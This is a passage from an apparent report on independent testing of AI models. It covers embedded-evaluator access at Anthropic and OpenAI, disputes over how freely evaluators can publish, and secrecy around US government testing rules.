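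Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing does not depend on that interest.

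Some companies have begun to provide this kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR will see such information and publish its conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

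It is less clear how freely the examiners can report. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who say the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose their own examiners. Another source told Reuters that what the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. Readers of a report may therefore be unable to tell what the company removed, even if the examiner saw enough to judge the model.

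Government testing can raise the same problem. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Keeping a model's weaknesses confidential can protect people from attackers, but if the testing rules are also secret, outsiders cannot judge what passing the tests means.
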